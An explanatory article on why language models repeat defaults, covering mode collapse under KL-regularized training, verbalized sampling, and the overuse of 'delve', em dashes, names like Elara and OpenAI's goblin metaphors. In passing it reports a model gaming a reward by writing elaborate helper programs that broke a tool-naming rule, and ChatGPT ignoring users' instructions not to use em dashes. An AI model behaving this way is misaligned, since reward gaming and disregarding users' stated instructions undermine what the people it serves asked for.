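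Better reward models would not solve the problem because, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out, even a reward model that predicts raters' choices perfectly can preserve their typicality bias.

### Amplifying an old preference or adding a new one

The formula for the optimum helps distinguish a default that comes from pretraining from one that post-training adds. The frequency factor, π_ref^γ, makes the reference model's most likely responses even more likely. If the police-report joke was the most common coffee joke on the web, pretraining made it the model's most likely coffee joke and preference training made it likelier still. Both stages then contributed to the repetition, but pretraining determined which joke was repeated.

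The reward factor, exp(r_true/β), can promote an answer that was rare before. Zhang and colleagues define r_true as real usefulness, but any preference in the reward that is unrelated to typicality works the same way. For example, the reward may happen to favour one kind of word, as with OpenAI's goblin metaphors. For the 10% joke to overtake the 30% joke, its reward must be higher by more than β · γ · ln 3. With β = 0.1, that margin is 0.11 without typicality bias and 0.33 with γ = 3. A stronger bias toward familiar text makes it harder, though not impossible, for post-training to establish a new habit.

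This division is less clear in practice because the reference model has usually been through SFT, while raters still favour text that is typical in general. The optimal policy is then proportional to π_SFT · π_base^(α/β) · exp(r_true/β), so it keeps the preferences learned in SFT, and the raters' bias shifts it toward text to which the base model assigns high probability.

SFT alone can also amplify common answers. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared one-word answers from 105 models. Three series of models included checkpoints from intermediate stages of training. In all three, the range of answers narrowed most during SFT, towards answers the base model already preferred. No rater compares answers at that stage, so typicality bias in preference data can't be the whole explanation. Across the census, the most common answer was about twice as dominant as it is among people, which suggests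 the models do more than reproduce human habits.

Some defaults in the census look more like additions. Anthropic's Fable 5 answered "gouda" in all eight runs, which was not the most common answer among the models. Developers train on much of the same web text, so a fixed answer that differs from the common one is more likely to come from one developer's particular data or rewards. The census results can't distinguish between these two causes.

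### Collapse without biased raters

Typicality bias may not even be necessary for a model to repeat itself. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the training objective is enough. They start from the same optimum and compare two answers, A and B:

log(π*(A) / π*(B)) = log(π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)) + (r(A) − r(B)) / β.

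When β is small, small differences in reward produce very large differences in probability. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that value, if two answers start out equally likely and one has a reward 0.1 higher, it ends up about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. If, in the coffee example, the least common joke scores just 0.01 higher than the other four, its weight grows by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and its share rises from 10% to 99.96%. A reward model is unlikely to give five jokes exactly the same score, so perfect training with a weak penalty would produce one joke almost every time.

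This accounts for the strength of the repetition better than typicality bias does, but it doesn't explain why the winning joke is a familiar one. A chance difference in reward could favour any of the five. The two explanations fit together, since a consistent bias toward typical text would give the familiar joke a slightly higher reward, and a small β would magnify that advantage. With β at 0.001, the 20-token joke from the HelpSteer calculation would have a γ of about 30. Zhang and colleagues describe the bias as worsening the algorithmic causes of collapse.

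In RLVR, by contrast, every correct answer usually earns the same reward, so the reward difference is zero and the correct answers keep the proportions they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β. Five equally rewarded jokes would stay at 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%. GX-Chen and colleagues still object, because they want all high-reward answers to have a high probability, and a correct answer that was very rare in the reference model remains very rare compared with the others. This part of their argument does not explain why a model becomes less varied than its base model, because leaving a rare answer rare does not reduce variety.

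*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove the seemingly opposite result that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Here, preventing collapse means that every answer with nonzero probability in the reference model keeps a nonzero probability after training. The proof is correct, but the guarantee is weak. With γ = 7, the fifth joke still has a probability of 0.03%, so a user would have to ask about 3,000 times to expect to hear it once.

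GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy that amounts to typicality bias in reverse. Their method, MARA, takes all answers above a chosen reward threshold and raises the reward of those that the reference model finds less likely. For an answer *y* above the threshold, the new reward is

R(z) + β · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)),

where *z* is a good answer that serves as a reference point, for example the most likely one. In terms of the earlier formula, α is now −β, so γ is 0 and the base model's preferences among good answers cancel out. Each of the five jokes would get 20%. The researchers report that the method improved variety in language models and in models that design molecules, with no loss of quality. This shows that the choice of reward affects how varied the answers are, though not that typicality bias caused the original loss.

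Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look at the path of training instead of its end point, and find a problem even among equally rewarded answers. If *a* is how far an answer's reward exceeds the current average, training without a penalty changes the balance between answers *i* and *j* at the rate

d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢ · aᵢ − pⱼ · aⱼ.

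When two good answers have the same *a*, the more probable one gets the larger update because the model produces it more often, and this widens its lead. The KL penalty counteracts this effect but does not remove it. The effect weakens as worse answers disappear, and it stops when all answers earn the same reward, because *a* is then zero for all of them. Sinha and colleagues correct for the effect by dividing each reward by how often that answer appears in the current group of samples. In a simple grid task with several equally good goals, ordinary training settled mostly on one, while the corrected version reached all of them.

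How much this matters for real language models is less clear. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the reinforcement learning stage of OLMo-3 had no KL penalty, so GX-Chen's formula does not describe it and nothing opposed the feedback that Sinha and colleagues describe. Yet the models that went through only this stage kept most of the base model's variety. Such training may eventually lead to collapse, but developers can stop long before then.

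### Asking for five jokes at once

If post-training has only changed the ranking of the jokes, a different request might bring out the others. Zhang and colleagues reason that a collapsed model gives the most probable response to any prompt, which is one particular joke when the user asks for a coffee joke but a list of five when the user asks for five. Their method, Verbalized Sampling, also asks for probabilities, as in "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities." The user can then pick from the list at random, with or without those probabilities as weights.

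They also prove that a list with probabilities could reproduce the base model's distribution, but not that a post-trained model will write such a list. A model might come close, because Jang and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models could describe a distribution even when they couldn't sample from it. When asked to choose evenly among several options, the models picked the same one in more than 94% of calls.

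Zhang and colleagues compared several kinds of prompt on 100 poems, 100 stories and 100 joke topics, with 30 answers to each. Their diversity score is the semantic distance used in the OLMo-3 study, expressed as a percentage. These are the averages across models.

| Prompt | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per request | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| One answer after step-by-step thinking | 12.2 | 23.2 | 39.9 |
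| One more answer at each turn of a conversation | 14.9 | 26.0 | 57.6 |
| A list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| A list of five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Verbalized Sampling produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests, and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. The gains were greater in larger models, but smaller ones sometimes wrote worse answers. In a test that asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for answers with a probability below a given threshold, lowering the threshold increased diversity further.

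Rewording the prompt therefore gets the model to tell jokes other than the coffee joke. Post-training had not erased these jokes, and the model needed no examples to produce them. A clearer prompt also helped on Memo Trap.

### Whether the probabilities help

Asking for a plain list of five provided 89% of the gain from Verbalized Sampling on jokes, 66% on poems and 59% on stories. On a scale from 1 to 4, people rated the variety of pairs of jokes an average of 1.83 for direct requests, 2.93 for lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. The probabilities seemed to matter more for stories, which averaged 2.74, 2.76 and 3.06.

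The result may have a simpler explanation than recovery of the base model's distribution. When a model writes a list of five jokes, the earlier ones are in its context, and such lists rarely repeat a joke. Asking for another joke at each turn also keeps the earlier jokes in context, and it worked nearly as well.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found no clear benefit from the probabilities in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*. They usually prompted the model to list all the answers it could. They measured *diversity coverage*, the total quality score of all the different answers divided by the highest possible total for that number of answers. They also tested a version of Verbalized Sampling in a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message. The table shows coverage in percent for 200 answers to each of 92 open-ended questions.

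| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| List all answers | 26.1 | 24.8 |
| List all answers with probabilities | 23.8 | 19.6 |
| System prompt, all answers | 24.6 | 16.9 |
| System prompt, all answers with probabilities | 25.5 | 17.5 |

The plain request did best with both models. Adding probabilities lowered its coverage but slightly raised the system prompt's. Since the probabilities had no consistent effect, the system prompt's poor result with GPT-4o seems to come mainly from its format. Results were also mixed on 23 simple questions with a fixed set of answers, such as the countries of North America. With up to 50 answers, adding probabilities to the plain request raised Llama's coverage from 88.6% to 89.8% and lowered GPT-4o's from 89.8% to 84.3%.

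These results only partly conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues. Both studies found that asking for several answers at once produces more variety than asking repeatedly for one. They differ on whether asking for probabilities adds anything, and part of that difference may come from the measures and prompts. Zhang and colleagues asked for five answers at a time and measured how far apart they were. Liu and colleagues asked for all of them and counted only distinct answers, weighted by quality. They also compared the two methods on only two models.

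Asking for probabilities did help in one of Zhang's experiments. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 1,000 mathematics questions with each kind of prompt, and the researchers then fine-tuned three small models on the questions and another model's solutions. When GPT-4.1 had written the questions, the small models scored 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points higher with Verbalized Sampling than with plain lists. With Gemini's questions, the gain was only 0.3 to 1.6 points. Any benefit from asking for probabilities probably depends on the task and the model, and it is smaller than the benefit of asking for a list.

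In Liu's experiments, answers further down a list were worse and varied more in quality. With a model chosen at random for each question, 50 requests for a single answer produced about 14 different answers, with an average quality of 4.9 out of 10. Asking for all possible answers produced about 28 different ones, but their average quality was 3.7 and they were much shorter. Someone who wants one good joke may do better with the usual prompt, even if it produces the same joke again.

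### What a prompt can and cannot repair

Karouzos and colleagues conclude from their OLMo-3 study that the loss of diversity "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning after training has finished. This appears to contradict the results with lists, but the conclusion is broader than their experiment supports. The only inference-time change they tested was switching off the models' written reasoning. They did not ask for lists, with or without probabilities, so their evidence doesn't rule out such a remedy.

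Changing how the program samples tokens is another possible remedy, and pessimism about this one has better support. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, studied 14 models and found that the models put most of the probability on a few acceptable tokens. The other acceptable tokens rank far lower, mixed with tokens that make no sense. A higher temperature therefore brings in nonsense, as it did with text-davinci-002, while cutting off the unlikely tokens removes many good answers. These losses multiply over a long text because they can occur at every token. The problem remains in recent models. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to name a random city, it repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile".

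Some ways of rewording the request also fail to produce variety. In the one-word census, asking for an unusual answer usually produced the same unusual answer, so the request only gave the model a new default. Asking for five jokes works better because a single response has to contain more than one.

Even a successful prompt doesn't change the default. A model that has just listed five coffee jokes will probably return to the one about the police report when a new user asks for a coffee joke. In this narrower sense, Karouzos and colleagues are right that the default has to be fixed in training. They suggest using examples from more sources, and possibly measuring the KL penalty in the other direction, averaged over the reference model's answers instead of the trained model's. GX-Chen and colleagues found that reversing the penalty doesn't guarantee variety, because the optimal model can also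 concentrate on a few answers.

Further fine-tuning is more promising. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* shows that some models are too uniform for a given dataset and others too varied, and that additional supervised fine-tuning moves both closer to the variety of the target text. For the coffee joke, this would mean training on many different jokes, so that a model asked for one joke doesn't always tell the same one.

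## Overused words, em dashes and character names

Some defaults are stylistic and can appear in almost anything a model writes. Readers noticed early on that ChatGPT used "delve" far more often than people do. Later, people complained about the em dash (the long dash that sets off part of a sentence) and about short stories whose main character was so often named Elara or Elias. Researchers disagree about where these habits come from.

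### The search for the source of "delve"

In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), Juzek and Ward listed 50 words whose use in biomedical abstracts on PubMed had jumped between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 write new abstracts for about 10,000 papers from 2020, and kept the 21 words that it used significantly more often than the human authors had, including "delves", "underscores" and "surpasses".

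ChatGPT does not seem to overuse these words simply because they were common in its pretraining data. OpenAI has not published that data, so Juzek and Ward checked likely sources, including scientific preprints, news and Wikipedia. The words were far rarer there than in ChatGPT's abstracts.

Another popular explanation is that OpenAI hired raters in countries such as Kenya and Nigeria, where "delve" is supposedly more common. Goedecke accepts this explanation for "delve" in *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?* But Juzek and Ward found no variety of English in which the 21 words were especially frequent. Their collection has only about a million words for most varieties, a small sample for studying rare words.

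They also measured the per-word uncertainty of the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 on the abstracts. The base model scored 1.62 on the human abstracts and 1.63 on ChatGPT's. The chat model, which had been post-trained, scored 1.05 and 0.89, so ChatGPT's abstracts were more predictable than the human ones only for that model. This points to post-training, but the comparison doesn't show whether SFT or RLHF is responsible, and the two sets of abstracts differed in more than their use of the 21 words.

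In their 2024 study, Juzek and Ward tested whether raters prefer these words by asking people to choose between abstracts with and without them. The result was inconclusive. Half of the test pairs had an abstract with "delve" in its first sentence, and participants seem to have become wary of that word.

### Overused words in Llama before and after post-training

Juzek and Ward returned to the question in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), using a newer pair of models, Llama 3.2 3B Base and Instruct. They had both models continue the first half of each of 9,853 abstracts from 2020, then counted words in the two sets of continuations, each more than two million words long.

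Earlier research had identified 32 words that language models overuse, and the Instruct model used 28 of them more often than the base model did. Instruct also used 814 words significantly more than Base, and it used 813 of those significantly more than the human authors did in the real second halves.

The increases for individual words are less reliable than the overall pattern. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words, but the first figure is based on only one or two uses in the base model's whole output. "Radar" also rose steeply, apparently because a few of the abstracts were about radar and only the Instruct model's output stayed on that subject.

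Juzek and Ward attribute the shift mainly to preference training, which for Llama 3 means DPO. Meta also gave the Instruct model supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but Juzek and Ward set this aside because they know of no evidence that it leads to overused words. That is a weak reason, given how much SFT alone changed the OLMo-3 models. Counting the same words in OLMo-3 after each stage of training would be a better test.

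### Do raters prefer the overused words?

The second half of the study tested the raters directly. Llama Instruct wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from the same keywords. Juzek and Ward kept versions of 90 to 110 words and discarded any that contained one of the 21 notorious words from 2024, so that participants would not react to "delve" again. They gave each remaining version a score, which adds up over its words *w*:

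score = sum of (percentage increase of *w* from Base to Instruct) / 1,000.

They then chose 30 pairs in which the two versions had similar lengths but very different scores, 7.2 on average against 1.7.

The researchers recruited the 400 participants from countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines because AI companies often hire raters there. Each participant saw 20 of the pairs and chose the abstract they preferred in each. After excluding nearly half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, the researchers had 4,039 choices. In 52.4% of these, participants preferred the version with more of the overused words.

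Juzek and Ward report that this differs significantly from an even split (p < 0.01), but their test treats every choice as independent, even though each person made up to 20 choices and each pair received about 135. They also fitted a regression that accounts for these repeated choices, which estimates the preference at 52.4% with a standard error of about 1.6 points. The regression's very small p-value shows only that the preference is above zero. The estimate is about 1.5 standard errors from 50%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

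Participants chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward had not planned this comparison, but they suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out, as "delve" had.

Even a small preference can matter if it is real, because training can magnify it. In the model of ratings that Zhang and colleagues used for typicality bias, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.524 / 0.476), or about 0.096. With a KL penalty weight β of 0.1, ideal training would multiply the preferred abstract's probability relative to the other's by e^0.96, or about 2.6. With β at 0.01, the factor would be about 15,000.

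The cause of such a preference would still be unclear. Juzek and Ward mention the raters' age and dialect, and also the task, since someone who skims an unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality. If skimming is the cause, excluding the least attentive participants may have weakened the effect. None of the abstracts in the experiment contained "delve", the word that started the discussion, so the results can't show that raters favoured it.

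### Old books, markdown and taste

People have proposed even more theories about the em dash. Goedecke notes that GPT-3.5 did not overuse it, while GPT-4o used about ten times as many and GPT-4.1 used more still. He therefore rejects explanations that would apply to any language model, such as the idea that a dash saves tokens or leaves more ways to continue the sentence. He also rejects the raters' dialect as a cause, because dashes made up only 0.022% of words in a set of Nigerian English texts, about a tenth of the usual rate in English.

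He thinks models picked up the em dash from old printed books, which use more dashes than recent ones. According to a study he cites, dash use peaked around 1860 at about 3.5 per 1,000 words, compared with 2.5 to 2.75 in recent decades. Court filings show that Anthropic began scanning books in February 2024, and he assumes that OpenAI did something similar between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

The main problem is that the effect would be too small. Text from 1860 has only about 30% more dashes than modern text, so even a model trained on nothing else would not use ten times as many. Some classics come close to the models' rates. *Jane Eyre* has one dash for every 90 words, or 11 per 1,000, according to the 99% Invisible podcast episode *The Em Dash*. But to get its dashes from those books, a model would have to imitate their punctuation closely and nothing else about them. Goedecke himself wonders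 why AI prose doesn't read more like *Moby-Dick*, and he told the podcast that the theory was "pure speculation".

Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, proposes that the em dash habit comes from a different source in the training data, markdown. Markdown is a way of formatting plain text in which hash signs mark headings, asterisks mark bold text and hyphens mark list items. Much of the technical and educational writing on the web uses it. The em dash isn't part of markdown, but Freeburg argues that models learn from markdown to use dashes of all kinds as boundaries between ideas. When a prompt requires ordinary prose, headings and lists disappear, but the em dash can stay because it is also normal punctuation. On this account, post-training determines how often a model uses it.

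The third explanation is that users like em dashes. When the podcaster Theo Von asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about them, Altman replied that many users liked them, "so we added more em dashes". He thought there were now too many. This is the only account from someone with direct knowledge of a model's training, and it implies that the habit was a deliberate choice. But Altman's remark was casual and didn't explain how OpenAI had added the dashes, and 99% Invisible doubts that it fully explains the habit. It also doesn't explain why Claude and DeepSeek use em dashes, unless they picked up the habit from ChatGPT's text or their own users had the same taste.

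These explanations could both be true, since a model could learn to use em dashes in pretraining and then use them more often after post-training. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026), a study of medical preprints, leaves open whether edited prose in the pretraining data, rewards in post-training, or both are responsible.

### What happens when a prompt bans the dash

Freeburg asked 12 post-trained models for 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics, with and without an instruction to avoid markdown. Freeburg also tested four of the models with an instruction to avoid both markdown and em dashes. The table shows em dashes per 1,000 words.

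| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| Markdown banned | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Markdown and em dashes banned | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0 | 0 |

For comparison, eight published essays by human writers averaged 3.23, with a range from 0.33 to 17.12. When explicitly told not to use dashes, GPT-4.1 cut its usual number by two-thirds but still used more than these writers did on average.

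The ban was less effective in longer texts. When Freeburg asked for 5,000 words on three of the topics, GPT-4.1 used 14.03 dashes per 1,000 words without a ban and 6.97 with one, so it removed only about half. Claude Opus 4.6 still used none. A model can break a ban in nearly every sentence of an essay, but only once in a one-word answer of the kind Rana studied.

These results provide less clear evidence of the dash's origin. The markdown ban removed almost all headings, lists and bold text from every model's output, but it cut dashes by 98% in Claude Opus 4.6 and by 29% in GPT-4.1. Freeburg infers from the surviving dashes that they pass as prose. But the near-total drop in Claude could equally support the theory, if the model treats dashes as formatting. If both outcomes fit the theory, the test is weak evidence for it, and Freeburg acknowledges that the theory is hard to falsify. Counting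 semicolons or parentheses in the same essays would have helped, since a markdown ban should leave ordinary punctuation in place.

The variation between models is better evidence. Their developers train on much of the same web text, yet the rates without a ban ranged from 0 to more than 11. Keleher's *Your dashes suggest which model you’re copy-pasting from* found a similar gap in a small informal test, where GPT-4.1 used dashes about three times as often as GPT-4o. The models also differed in spacing, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 putting spaces around all 62 of its em dashes and GPT-4.1 leaving them out in 52 of 58. These differences suggest that each developer's choices matter a great deal, although those choices include pretraining data as well as post-training.

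Freeburg directly compared only one base model with its assistant. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B produced 0.49 dashes per 1,000 words, and the Instruct version produced none. Meta's post-training seems to have removed the dash. The zero is fairly reliable, because two Llama assistants also wrote about 40,000 words without a dash in the main experiment. The base model's rate reflects only four dashes in 8,186 words, which could all come from one essay.

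Freeburg reads those four dashes as the latent tendency that other companies then amplified. They show that the base model could produce dashes, but it used them at less than a sixth of the human average rate, so pretraining had not made this model overuse them. Freeburg had no base versions of GPT-4.1, Claude or DeepSeek V3, which do overuse the dash, so it is unknown whether pretraining caused the overuse in those models. The exact rates are also uncertain, because there were ten essays per model and the essays differed widely. GPT-4.1's rate under the markdown ban was 9.10 in the first experiment and 8.20 in the second.

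### OpenAI's fix and the disappearing dash

In November 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would now obey custom instructions not to use em dashes. Custom instructions apply to all of a user's conversations. Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen* notes that ChatGPT had previously ignored such requests. heise online's *Sam Altman* quotes a more cautious statement from the company, that ChatGPT was "now better at not using em dashes". Gizmodo's *ChatGPT achieves a new level of intelligence* points out that the default had not changed, and that an apology OpenAI had ChatGPT write for "ruining the em dash" contained one.

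The fix appears to have held up, at least in short texts. In Freeburg's tests a few months later, GPT-5.4 used no dashes when told not to. Freeburg put the ban in the prompt and sent it through OpenAI's developer interface, so the tests don't directly show whether custom instructions work in ChatGPT. The model's default rate had also fallen to around one dash per 1,000 words, so there were far fewer dashes for the ban to prevent.

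Since then, overuse of em dashes has nearly vanished from several leading models. The marketing agency Graphite counted em dashes in articles that models wrote on nearly 10,000 topics human writers had also covered. The rate fell from 2.92 per 1,000 words in Claude Opus 5 to 0.015 in Opus 5.5, far below the human rate, according to Franzen's *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (2026). GPT-6 Astra used about 88% fewer than the human writers, according to 爱范儿's *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味* (2026), a Chinese article. The same article reports that Claude Fable 5.2 used about one dash in every 20 replies, down from 6.4 per reply in the previous version. Its replies were also 43% shorter, but that explains very little of the drop.

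Such a sudden change between neighbouring versions looks like the result of deliberate training. Graphite's chief AI officer suspects this too, though Anthropic has not explained what it changed. If that suspicion is right, post-training can remove the habit, as it apparently did in Llama. This doesn't prove that post-training created the habit, since the same training could suppress a pattern learned from books.

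Removing the em dash left most of the model's other habits in place, and some grew. In Graphite's articles, Opus 5.5 used "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5 and "is especially helpful" 12 times as often. The number of expressions that the model used at least twice as often as human writers fell only from 2,666 to 2,548. Nothing suggests that removing the dash caused these increases.

Some of these habits may also enter pretraining data. Pew Research Center analysed 490,000 English web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use for training. Use of a set of words that AI models favour, such as "intricate", "tapestry" and "underscore", rose from about 12 per 10,000 words at the start of 2023 to about 26 a year later. A base model pretrained on recent web pages could therefore learn a preference that began in another model's post-training.

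### Where Elias and Elara come from

Character names are easier to trace because a name like Elara is rare enough to search for in training data. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using simple prompts such as "Write a story." Elias appeared in 26.5% of the stories, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%. Just over half had a lighthouse. At least one of 11 words (the three names, "lighthouse" and seven occupations) appeared in 88.3% of the stories.

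The researchers compared these rates with those in contemporary novels and in OLMo-3's public training data. The table gives uses per million words.

| Word | Models' stories | Published novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| Lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

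Pretraining frequency can't explain the names. Typicality bias doesn't obviously explain them either, because it favours text that the base model already finds likely, and Elara was very rare in pretraining. Post-training data is a better candidate, but even there fewer than 4% of the 78,958 stories contained any of the 11 words. The share rose from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the preferred answers for DPO and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

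That rise suggests the later stages favoured such stories, though the study doesn't show how. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content in many of the other stories, which would make stories about Elias and his lighthouse a safe choice, but they did not test this. They also counted only the preferred answer in each DPO pair, so the study doesn't show whether raters chose these stories more often than they rejected them. The figures for the models' stories combine all four models, but the training data is only OLMo-3's.

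### When a favourite name is forbidden

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, tested what happens to the remaining names when a prompt bans the most common ones. They generated 44,782 stories with 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. Each story had to include five objects or ideas that they supplied as pictures or words.

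Their main measure is the chance that two randomly chosen characters from a model's stories have the same name. If there are *N* characters and a name occurs *c* times, this is

(sum of c · (c − 1) over all names) / (N · (N − 1)).

If five of ten characters are called Elara and the other five all have different names, the chance that two characters picked at random share a name is 5 × 4 / (10 × 9), or 22%. If a ban on Elara produces three characters called Hemlock and seven with different names, the chance falls to 3 × 2 / 90, or about 7%. The names are more varied after the ban, but the model now repeats Hemlock instead of Elara.

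Something similar happened in the real stories when the researchers gave each model a list of its own 20 most frequent names and told it not to use them. On average, the chance of a shared name fell from 7.3% to 1.6%. Names that were common beforehand had accounted for almost all of the 7.3%, but they contributed only 0.2 points under the ban. Previously uncommon names rose from about 0.3 points to 1.4. Hemlock replaced Tiber in Gemma 3 27B, Veyra replaced Elias in Ministral 3 14B, and Zog replaced Elara in Qwen 3.6 35B.

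Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this a balloon effect and write that the new names are just as concentrated as the old ones. Their own averages show a weaker effect, in which another name becomes the most common but has a much smaller share. The most common name made up 21% to 23% of characters without the ban and 8% with it.

The ban also changed the kind of name models chose. In English, 52% of names chosen without a ban appeared in an official register of real first names, compared with 20% under the ban. In German the figure fell from 43% to 9%. The result was worst for Llama 3.3 70B, whose chance of a shared name rose from 2.8% to 8.1%. It normally gave characters proper names in only 12% of its stories, but it did so far more often when given a list of forbidden names, using Zorvath 78 times and Zephyrine 73 times.

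A general instruction to avoid clichéd names did not reduce repetition. Repetition rose slightly in 13 of the 20 models, though the average change was small enough to be due to chance. Reasoning before writing did not help either.

The most effective prompts changed how the model chose names. The model first wrote the story with placeholders, then proposed five sets of names with probabilities, as in Verbalized Sampling, and a program picked one set at random according to those probabilities. This reduced the chance of a shared name to 0.8%. But Elara remained the most common name in one Qwen model throughout a run of 209 stories, at 9% to 12% of characters. To remove such favourites, the program also had to count the names it used and reject any that became too frequent, which brought the average down to 0.4%. Because the program counted new names too, it could catch a replacement like Hemlock,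 which a fixed list can't do.

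## OpenAI's goblin metaphors

In late 2025, ChatGPT began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors, whatever the subject. One user, in *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, counted three goblins in four messages, including "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast". OpenAI investigated the habit and published what it found. Outsiders can only guess why models overuse the em dash and the name Elara, because they rarely see how a company trained its model.

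OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign of the habit to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked the company to include the word in the check. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming until a much bigger increase came with GPT-5.4.

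*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports that Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, also confirmed the rise by plotting how often successive GPT models used such words. Almost all the evidence about the cause, however, comes from OpenAI itself.

### A reward for playful answers

ChatGPT users can choose a personality, which adds a system prompt to their conversations. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality instructed the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response in Nerdy as in the rest of ChatGPT.

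The prompt alone could explain part of this, since asking for playful language makes odd metaphors more likely. But mentions of goblins had become more common with each new model, so OpenAI suspected that its training contributed. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks without those words. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

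This comparison doesn't show that the word "goblin" itself earned the higher score, because an answer that contains it is probably more playful in other ways too. Replacing "goblin" with a neutral word and scoring the answer again would separate the two effects, but OpenAI doesn't report trying this. The distinction hardly affects the outcome, because reinforcement learning makes the whole answer more probable, including the word "goblin". OpenAI also doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the difference in scores, which is a more serious gap.

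OpenAI's models probably learned the metaphor in pretraining. Ace Linguist (2026), a language blog, connects it to slang from Tumblr, where people call themselves things like "art goblin", and says the usage spread from there to Reddit. The blogger also found mentions of goblins in old chats that seemed to go back to GPT-4o, and OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

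Pretraining is a poor explanation for the rise, though. OpenAI argues that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly across personalities. In the formula that separates the reference model's frequencies from the reward, the increase comes from the reward, whereas the police-report joke probably led because of its frequency in the reference model. OpenAI published no counts from a base model, which would show how rare goblin metaphors were before post-training.

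### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written with the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of goblins also became more common in answers written without it. To see whether the style was transferring, the company tracked mentions of goblins and gremlins during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

A word's rate can rise by the same proportion with and without the prompt but still be much lower without it. For example, a tenfold rise could take the rate from 1% to 10% with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.1% without it. Training could produce this pattern by raising the word's score by a similar amount in every context. Adding 2.3 to a rare word's score makes the word about ten times as likely, however rare it was to begin with.

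The tracking is the closest thing to an experiment in OpenAI's account, because the company changed the prompt and kept the model the same. The two rates rose together. It is reasonable to infer that the Nerdy reward caused both increases, but another part of the training could have contributed. A direct test would train the same model twice, once with that reward and once without it, and OpenAI reports no such test.

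Rewarded styles have also spread in other training runs. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a model that learned to write small programs as tools. For a few training steps, programs with several helper functions tended to score well. The model then began to write elaborate helpers even when this broke the rule that a tool's declared name must match a function in it.

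Sometimes developers want this kind of spread. In a separate experiment, OpenAI mixed a small amount of data on beneficial traits, such as openness to correction, into reinforcement learning. The model improved on many tests of honesty and safety, including in domains and tasks the training had not covered.

### How GPT-5.5 picked up the habit

GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it used the words "goblin" and "gremlin" more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded Nerdy conversations from the comparison. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers mention goblins. The model then mentions goblins more often, and some of its answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which makes the word even more likely.

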